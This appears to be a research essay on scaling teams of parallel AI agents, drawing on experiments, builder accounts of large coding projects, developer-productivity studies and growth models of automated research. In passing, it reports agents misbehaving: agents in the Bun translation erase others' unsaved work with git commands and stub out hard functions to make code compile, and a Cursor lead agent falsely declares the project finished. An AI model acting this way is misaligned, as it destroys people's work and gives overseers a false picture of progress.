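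On 11 of the tasks, the researchers tested clearing the context and running several copies separately. Clearing a single agent's context raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, and running four copies without clearing their contexts raised it to 0.57. Doing both raised it to 0.71. The fresh copies had the same weights and files as the leader, so they benefited from not having its earlier reasoning in their contexts. A saved context spares a new copy the work of learning a project, but it can also pass on an approach that has stopped working.

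Fork-and-flush could also save time. Its four-copy rounds use about 72% of the budget, and if the copies in each round work at the same time, the whole process takes about 46% as long as a single run. Four separate runs would take only 25% as long, but none of them could build on what the others had found.

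## Reports from builders who ran large teams of agents on one project

The largest team in the controlled experiments had 32 agents, and most jobs took minutes or hours. Companies that sell AI models and coding tools have run much larger teams on single projects for days or weeks, and several of their engineers have published detailed accounts. Some obstacles they describe, such as hundreds of agents overloading one disk, don't arise in small experiments. But each account covers a single project, and hardly any compare the team with a smaller one.

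### Searching in parallel

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the feature that lets Claude research a question on the web. An orchestrator plans the search and usually starts three to five agents, which look into different parts of the question at the same time, each in its own context. The orchestrator then combines their findings or orders more searches, and a final agent adds citations.

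In Anthropic's internal test, a Claude Opus 4 agent directing helpers that ran the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided up the work and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The 90.2% gain therefore probably comes from the extra tokens as well as from teamwork. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores, and Anthropic concludes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".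 It is unclear whether one agent could have used four times the tokens as effectively, because its context would have filled up.

Early versions wasted much of the budget. The orchestrator sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. When its only instruction was to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others ran the same searches about supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then had the orchestrator give every helper an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries. The orchestrator still waited for a whole batch of helpers to finish before doing anything else, so one slow search could hold up the team. Even so, running the helpers and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

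Anthropic thought at the time that most coding suited teams badly, because it has fewer parts that agents can do independently.

### The argument for one agent and one context

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had made a stronger version of that point a day earlier. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator that has to produce a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple phone game. It asks one agent for a background with green pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves wrongly, and the orchestrator has to combine two parts built on misunderstandings.

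Copying the original request to both agents usually leaves out much of what the orchestrator learned while deciding how to split the job. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share their full history of actions as well as their messages. But two agents that start with the same history still can't see each other's work in progress. The bird and the background may each be fine but clash in visual style, because every action involves decisions that nobody wrote down. This leads to his second principle, that conflicting decisions produce bad results. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that parallel agents may use different programming interfaces for the same purpose, or write the same code twice.

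Yan recommends using one agent that does everything in sequence and can see its whole history. If a job is too long for the agent's context, a second model can compress the history into the main events and decisions, though he admits this is hard to get right. He expected his objection to using multiple agents to weaken as models learn to communicate better.

Shared weights weaken Yan's argument a little, since two copies have the same default tastes and would probably make some of the unwritten decisions the same way. But in CooperBench, pairs of agents running the same model still solved far fewer tasks than one agent that wrote both features, as the argument predicts.

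### Sixteen agents and one bug

In February 2026, Anthropic published Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

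The agents had no orchestrator and sent each other no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, then merged the others' changes into it and uploaded the result. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them. Every session started with an empty context, so agents spent a good deal of time working out the state of the project, and Carlini had them keep progress notes for later sessions.

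Compilers have large public test suites, so while hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

Running the agents in parallel stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel. The kernel either compiles and runs or it doesn't, so the team effectively had one failing test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which meant 15 of them added nothing.

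Carlini made the job divisible again by using GCC, the standard open-source compiler, which already compiles the kernel correctly. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, the problem was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again to find which ones caused the failure.

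For example, a kernel might have 3,000 files, 30 of which the new compiler gets wrong. Compiling all 3,000 with it gives every agent the same crash, even though the 30 bugs are independent. An agent that compiles a random 100 files with it, and the rest with GCC, has about a 63% chance of including at least one bad file, and can then find that file by halving the sample about seven times. Any particular bad file is in a given agent's sample only one time in 30, so two agents rarely chase the same bug. The method missed faults that appear only when two files go wrong together, and Carlini needed another technique for those.

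The project also showed where adding copies stops helping. Claude's compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Toward the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several limitations without fully succeeding. He judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. A seventeenth copy would have had the same abilities, but a better model had made a large difference before. The earlier Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project.

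Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and took the project as a sign that design and judgment matter more when AI automates the writing of code.

### Twenty agents with the output of two or three

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried to have a team of agents build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first teams organized themselves. Agents of equal rank read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, to prevent clashes.

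Agents held the lock on a shared file too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. By Amdahl's formula, twenty agents would get the same speedup on a job that was 30% to 47% serial. Building a browser is not inherently that serial, and the delay came from agents queuing for one file.

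Carlini's 16 agents also organized themselves and used locks, but he reports no such queue. This is probably because each agent locked one task at a time, so their locks conflicted only when two agents wanted the same task, while Cursor's agents all needed the same file.

Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that an agent's update fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This removed much of the waiting, but with no agent in charge, the agents chose small, safe changes and left the difficult parts of the browser alone.

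The next designs gave agents different jobs, and Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* why two of them also failed. In the first, a planner wrote a full plan, a lead agent assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. The slowest worker held up each round, and the plan couldn't change when workers discovered something. In the second, the lead agent planned continuously while also supervising, reviewing and merging. With too much to do, it stopped launching workers, did tasks itself and wrongly announced that the project was finished.

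The design that worked is a tree of planners and workers. The planner at the top is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes a single task and works on its own copy of the code, with no information about the other workers. It then sends one report to the planner that set the task, including anything uncertain or unexpected.

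Cursor also removed an agent it had added to check and merge everything, because hundreds of workers had to go through it, and let workers merge their own changes instead. Asking workers to make every change free of errors also held up work, because one typo stopped everybody and many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other. Lin's team decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and have an agent clean up a copy before release. Carlini, by contrast, had tightened his checks late in the project because new work kept breaking old work. Strict checking makes agents wait, while loose checking leaves errors that disrupt other agents' work, so the best setting probably depends on how many agents there are and how fast they find and fix each other's errors.

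In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview about the browser, Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine, and that most of their changes merged without conflict. Lin's written account puts the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour. The browser's commit history held nearly 30,000 commits at the time of the interview, so the week-long final run averaged under 180 an hour even if it produced all of them.

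Hardware also limited the agents. Hundreds of agents compiling one large program at the same time overloaded the disk. In a later run, splitting the program into many separate packages greatly reduced the time agents spent waiting for the compiler and raised throughput several times over, with no change to the agents themselves.

The browser had more than a million lines of code after about a week. In Willison's interview, it loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly and without JavaScript, which an agent had disabled while others were still building that part. Lin never intended anyone to use the browser. Vague instructions led to poor results. Agents told to implement the web standards spent time on obscure features that few sites use. They also imported outside libraries for parts Lin had wanted them to write, since he had never told them which libraries to avoid.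 The first simple version had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on his specification.

Lin began by asking whether ten times the computing power would bring ten times the "meaningful throughput". He concluded that the final design's token throughput scales linearly "in a useful manner". But tokens are an input, and he doesn't measure in either of his posts how much sooner 200 agents finish something than 20 do.

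### Translating half a million lines

The most thoroughly documented success is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its engineers had written most of it in Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of those mistakes. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes translating all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, using copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5, up to 64 at once. This cost about $165,000 at list prices.

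Sumner did some serial work first. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and had it write the answers down as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the memory for every field in the program's data structures should last. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

From then on, software assigned the work in about 50 successive workflows. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or fixed a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. A team of 64 therefore ran 16 such loops, with only 16 agents producing new work at a time. The reviewers were also copies of Claude, but each saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

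About two minutes into the full run, some agents, which all shared one folder, ran git commands that set aside or erased everyone's unsaved changes. Giving each agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and made four copies with 16 agents on each. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

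As in the C compiler project, automatic checks determined how the work was divided. None of the translated code ran at first. Once the agents had written all of it, the Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the software sorted by package and file and divided among the agents. The queue then consisted of failing commands, and later of failing tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one platform, the suite has more than 60,000 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks.

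Some stages of the rewrite could use many more agents than others. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting the tests to pass. Sumner's hourly record shows 3,806 of the project's 6,502 commits on 6 May and fewer than 130 on 13 May, the day before he merged the new version. Commits vary in size, so this is a rough guide, but it fits a job that was easy to share among agents in the middle and harder to share at the end. Some tests took over a minute, others used up the machine's network connections, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

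Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for a software engineer, their 6,000 hours would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so the copies cost perhaps a quarter to half as much and were about 30 times faster. The comparison leaves out Sumner's own time, which he spent mostly watching and correcting the workflows.

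The translated program passed every test on all six platforms before Sumner merged it. Anthropic's Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy. The translation is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Two reviewers had checked every line, so at least three copies of Claude missed most of these faults, as one would expect if their errors are correlated.

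### What Cognition has said since

In April 2026, a month before the Bun translation, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition now uses several agents in its own products, within limits. He still thinks agents that write code in parallel make conflicting decisions, and he calls free-form swarms of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". In his view, using several agents works when one writes and the others read, review or advise.

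In Cognition's main example, one Devin agent reviews another's finished changes and finds two bugs on average, about 58% of them severe. That average doesn't show how many bugs both agents missed. The reviewer does best without any of the coding agent's context. Yan says this is because it has to work out what the code does from the code alone, so it questions instructions that the coding agent simply followed, and because its short context makes it less prone to context rot. Cai's group found a similar benefit from fresh contexts.

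Cognition also sells a version in which a manager agent splits a large task among other Devins. Making it work took more effort than the company expected. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they hadn't read. They also assumed the agents under them had the same information they did, the same mistake copies made in the CooperBench experiments. Agents didn't pass discoveries to one another unless Cognition built that in.

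Yan replies that the compiler and browser projects have "a simple, verifiable success criterion", which most real software lacks. The Bun translation is a partial answer to this, since many people use Bun and 16 agents worked on the translation at a time. But it also had an unusually clear criterion, so it is consistent with his explanation.

### What the successful projects had in common

| Project | Automatic test of correctness | Existing specification | Comparison with fewer agents |
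|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | None during the search | None | One agent, with fewer tokens |
| C compiler | Public test suites, and GCC | The C language, as GCC compiles it | None |
| Browser | Rust compiler, and screenshots compared with correct ones | Published web standards | None with the final design |
| Bun translation | Over 60,000 tests, and the Rust compiler | The Zig program | None |

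All three coding projects had an automatic test that let each agent check its work without a person or an orchestrator having to look. The test also broke a large project into a list of small faults that agents could fix separately. Whether a test can divide the work this way depends on how it is built. The kernel was one indivisible problem until Carlini changed the test so that agents could work on separate parts of it.

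The specification matters because it settles in advance the decisions that Yan worries about. Agents translating Bun didn't have to agree on what a function should do, since the Zig version already did it. The agents building Cursor's browser had web standards that define how a page should look, and they made progress on that. But they had no document covering which features to build first or which libraries to avoid, and they made mistakes in those decisions.

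Web research worked without a test or a specification because its agents only read, and the orchestrator alone wrote the answer. Two agents that read the same page waste some tokens, but neither can break the other's work. This arrangement fits Yan's rule that one agent should do the writing.

Few projects meet these conditions as fully. A company designing a new product has no correct version to compare with, and often doesn't know what it wants until it has seen a draft. It could write tests and a specification first, but people would have to make the decisions in them, and that work can't be shared among many agents in the same way. Anthropic reports in a guide to code migration that individual developers there moved ten packages, of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages within a month. This suggests that translation is a good use for copies, but it is little evidence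 of how well they would build new products.

### What such accounts can't show

None of the builders in the coding accounts measured a speedup, which would have required building the same thing with one agent, or at least with fewer. Cursor came closest by reporting that 20 agents had the output of two or three, but this compares a bad design with an estimate. Sumner compares 11 days for copies of a model with a year for human engineers, and the two groups differ in far more than number. The 64 copies could have been ten times as fast as one copy, or 40 times.

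Better models also make it hard to judge the effect of adding agents. Opus 4.5 failed at the job that Opus 4.6 did with the same kind of team, and Cursor got better results after switching to newer OpenAI models. Builders also changed their methods as they went. By the time a project succeeded, it had a better model, a better design and more agents, and readers can't tell from these accounts how much each one helped.

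Some projects are never reported publicly. While the Bun translation was under way, an engineer on the project wrote that there was a very high chance of throwing all the code out, in a comment quoted in Hacker News' *Bun's experimental Rust rewrite hits 99.8% test compatibility on Linux x64 glibc*. If that had happened, a long and detailed post about the project would have been less likely. The published accounts describe failed designs in unusual detail, but only from projects that eventually produced something that worked. The costs they report may also be incomplete. Sumner's $165,000 covers the work up to the merge, and Cursor gives no price, only "trillions" of tokens. At the Bun project's average price per token, each trillion would cost about $2 million, though Cursor used different models.

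The builders also have a commercial interest in these results. Anthropic sells tokens, which teams of agents use in large amounts, and it owns Bun, as Sumner discloses. Cursor sells coding agents. Cognition's 2025 warning against teams described how its own product worked, and the company changed its mind when it introduced new features. These interests don't make the figures false, and outsiders can check the compiler and the browser because their code is public. But a company chooses which project to attempt and when to write about it. Lin picked a browser partly because it is well specified and anyone can see whether it works.

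Anthropic could fill the largest gap. The Zig source, the guide and the tests still exist, so it could rerun the Bun translation with the same model, once with 16 copies and once with four, and compare the time, the cost and the number of regressions. At around $165,000 a run, that would cost about as much as one or two engineers for a year.

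## Studies of firms that compare AI activity with finished output

The builders of large agent teams each described one project, usually with nothing to compare it to. Studies of ordinary software developers can compare output before and after the developers started using AI, because thousands of them leave dated records of their work. These records show what happens to output when AI multiplies the work done at one stage and people still do the rest, though they don't include the number of AI copies.

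### How one human stage caps output

A hypothetical company has ten engineers who each work 40 hours a week. Every change to its program takes eight hours to write and two hours for a colleague to review, so the company finishes 40 changes a week. If agents take over all the writing, the engineers can review 200 changes a week, five times as many. Amdahl's formula gives the same fivefold limit for a job that is 20% serial.

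Two agents are enough to reach that limit if each writes a change in an hour and runs day and night. Together they write 336 changes a week, and a third agent only lengthens the queue for review. The gain is smaller if agents create new work for people. If an engineer has to spend an hour describing each change to an agent, the company finishes 133 changes a week. If only two of the ten engineers know the code well enough to review it, output doesn't rise, because in their 80 hours they can review only 40 changes, as many as the company finished before.

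The company could also raise the limit by having engineers review fewer changes. If they review only half, 400 can go out each week, 200 of them unreviewed.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

A pull request is a developer's proposed batch of changes to a shared program, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

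Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He's group therefore compared each developer's monthly count before and after they first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of anything that affected the whole company at once, such as the target. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. About 12% of that gain came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest grew with use.

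The size of the gain is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, give average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and productive developers may use it more.

Randomized trials avoid that problem but have others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in an early 2025 trial that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. In a follow-up (METR, 2026), developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero. METR warns that the speedup could be much higher for some developers and tasks missing from the follow-up.

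The company's developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features rose 2.1-fold. These figures don't measure the value of the added code.

The company put no limit on token use, so its records can also be used to roughly estimate the return on extra AI work. Spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Each doubling of spending was therefore associated with about 13% more pull requests. This probably understates the return, because Claude Code was replacing another tool, Cursor, during those months and the pull requests were getting larger. Even in April 2026, the company spent only about $19 on Claude Code for each of the 44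 pull requests per developer, so it could afford steeply diminishing returns.

### Where the extra work went

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were contributing, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the company's review rates to every 100 pull requests it had in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
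| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

Reviews with a written comment grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, as the ten-engineer example predicts. Output grew faster because the company merged most of the extra pull requests with a silent approval or no human review. Even so, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month.

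The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, and He's group found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure because they miss code that works but is hard to maintain. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories (the stores of code for individual projects) that the company had created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. He's group regards the results as an upper bound for the industry because the company was so favourable to AI.

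The link between AI and lighter review may partly reflect who uses AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects of 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without visible AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. That gap disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor. For a group of contributors called "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests by a person working with AI close without any explicit review.

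### From lines of code to releases

A pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured every stage from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions published for users. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete whole tasks on their own. The table shows output after a developer had adopted all three, relative to output without them.

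| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents that work alongside developers raised them by 20%, which together account for roughly the whole increase. Agents that work on their own, the closest of the three to a workforce of copies, therefore seem to have added almost nothing to releases, though the figures are rounded and could hide a small contribution.

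Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is very low. Suppose that AI's output A and human effort H count equally at some stage and both start at 1. With that elasticity, the stage produces

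Y = 1 / ∛(1/(2A³) + 1/(2H³)).

If A doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even if A grows without limit, Y rises by only 26%. But the estimate of 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the shrinking gains, so it is not separate evidence that human effort caused them. Developers may also have put more into each release, in which case the number of releases understates what they shipped.

As with He's company, nobody assigned the tools at random. A developer might install a new agent in the same week as starting a big project, and the project would account for some of the extra code. To guard against this, Demirer's group matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been about as active that day and over the previous 12 weeks. The two groups' output had moved in parallel before adoption, and the researchers repeated the analysis on coding tools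 without AI as a further check. Matching with a year earlier can't remove every difference between the two years. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

The last stage is getting people to use the software. Demirer's group looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 on most of them, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's. Total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of them had hardly any users. The extra applications may be worse, or people may be slow to discover them, which a workforce of copies can't do much about. The data can't separate these explanations.

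### Agents at Anthropic

AI developers run far more agents than the companies in these studies, and much of the evidence on what the agents achieve comes from the developers themselves. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Running around the clock, that many agents work as many hours a week as 126,000 full-time employees. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work without people in any area Anthropic measured.

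Those figures describe activity. As for the result, Anthropic publicly estimated in an August risk report that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a speedup above twofold plausible.

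METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

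*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

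Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR has found that such estimates can be quite unreliable. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work.

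Researchers disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic once estimated that it would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and estimates that staff would have to work at about five times normal speed, rather than the 40 times that Anthropic's estimate seems to imply.

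### Whether people will stay the bottleneck

The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company described this as an example of Amdahl's law. Such a bottleneck could be permanent, or AI could take over review too.

For code review, the second looks more likely. At He's company, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84% in just over a year, with no rise in reversals. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. However, Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Correlated errors become a bigger risk as automated review replaces human review.

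When AI takes over one human stage, the next human stage limits output. If AI took over all the reviewing at the company with ten engineers, and they spent 15 minutes deciding what each change should do, they could approve 1,600 changes a week. That is 40 times the original number, and the program's users may have no use for that many. AI could also take over some of those decisions. Demirer's data on applications suggest that the users' attention would be harder to replace, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relays a more extreme example from Anthropic, that no AI can learn what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed.

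Some human stages will remain because people want them to. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. The newsletter objects that nobody outside the company can verify the wait. If Anthropic keeps to it, running 3 million agents instead of 30,000 will not shorten it.

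## Growth models of AI research done by copies

Anthropic's figures are for research that people still direct. Economists use growth models to forecast what would happen if copies did all the research. These models are equations for how fast a technology improves given the effort spent on it, and many forecasts of sudden, very fast AI progress come from them. They usually represent the loss from parallel work as a single number, the parallelization penalty λ.

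### Why doubling the researchers doesn't double the progress

A company that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many chairs, because it can run a second factory just like the first. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. A second laboratory that repeats the first one's work produces the same ideas again, and a second copy of a blueprint adds no value because any number of people can use the first.

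The standard formula for the pace of research is

g = a × R^λ / S^β.

Here g is the rate at which the technology improves, R is research effort, S is the level the technology has already reached, and a is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have made the easy ones. The exponent λ works like the exponents for human teams, so if λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes research about 1.5 times as fast.

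Economists call the loss "stepping on toes". It includes duplicated effort, coordination costs and time spent waiting for earlier steps. Duplication alone can produce large losses. Suppose a field has 100 promising experiments and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers run about 9.6 different experiments and twenty run about 18.2, so the second ten are nearly as useful as the first. A hundred researchers run about 63 different experiments and two hundred run about 87, so doubling the group adds only 37%. Doubling it again adds 13%.

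In that example λ starts out close to 1 and falls toward 0 as the field fills up. A model with a fixed λ can therefore be accurate for observed team sizes but greatly overestimate what much larger teams would achieve. Copies may also spread across research directions less evenly than if they chose at random. When the nine copies of Claude in Anthropic's experiment chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches.

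### Where values of λ come from

Historical data can't separate λ from β. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, takes 18 times as much research input as it did in 1971. Two explanations fit this record equally well. If λ is 1, improvements have become 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.5, 18 times the input is worth only 4.2 times the original effort, and improvements have become 4.2 times harder to find.

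Research budgets usually grow gradually, so by the time a field has doubled its staff, it has also used up some of its easy ideas. Separating the effects of the two would require a sudden change in the number of researchers while the technology stayed the same.

The research group Forethought uses a λ of 0.6, which is an informed guess. In a footnote to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden write that they aren't aware of good evidence about λ's value and refer readers to the discussion in an earlier forecasting model.

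The closest measurements are probably those of human programming teams, and they disagree widely. Scholtes and colleagues' result implies an exponent of 0.14, Gote and colleagues' results imply 0.66 to 0.80, and Sornette and colleagues found about 1.33. These figures are for code written by one team on one project, whereas λ is meant to apply to discoveries. In a model of a whole field, λ must also account for separate laboratories unknowingly doing the same work.

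Copies could have a higher λ than people because they can start from a saved context and share results immediately, or a lower one because their ideas are more alike. Forecasters who apply a λ of 0.6 to copies assume these differences cancel out or are small.

### Thirty times the researchers at thirty times the speed

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company at the moment AI takes over all of its research. They replace every human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Computing power for experiments stays the same. They then estimate how much faster the company's software improves, where software means everything that makes AI better apart from more computing power, such as algorithms and training data.

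Their formula for research effort multiplies labour and compute, each raised to the power of 0.5, so doubling labour alone raises effort by 41%. The parallelization penalty lowers labour's exponent to 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. With that exponent, doubling the number of copies makes research only 23% faster, and it takes ten times as many copies to double the pace.

If the 900-fold increase in labour were treated entirely as extra copies, research would go about 7.7 times as fast (900^0.3). Forethought gets 15 instead, because it applies λ = 0.3 only to the number of copies. Having 30 times as many copies makes research 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5 (30^0.5), which gives 15. Treating speed separately is reasonable because faster copies also shorten the serial steps, which extra copies don't, but 15 is too high if experiments take most of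 the time.

The choice of method matters more when λ is low.

| λ | All 900-fold counted as copies | Speed exempt from λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 7.7 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 21 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

A fivefold change in λ changes the result less than fourfold if λ doesn't apply to speed, but 15-fold if extra speed is counted as extra copies. So when λ is uncertain, forecasts about fast copies are more reliable than forecasts about numerous copies.

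Davidson and Houlden compare the 15 with estimates obtained in other ways.

| Method | How many times faster software improves |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers, asked for the total effect | 10 |
| Five AI researchers, asked about each source of gain separately | 28 |
| *AI 2027*, from interviews about working with less compute | 21 |
| *AI 2027*, adding up particular gains, for AI that matches top human coders | 5 |
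| Forethought's formula | 15 |

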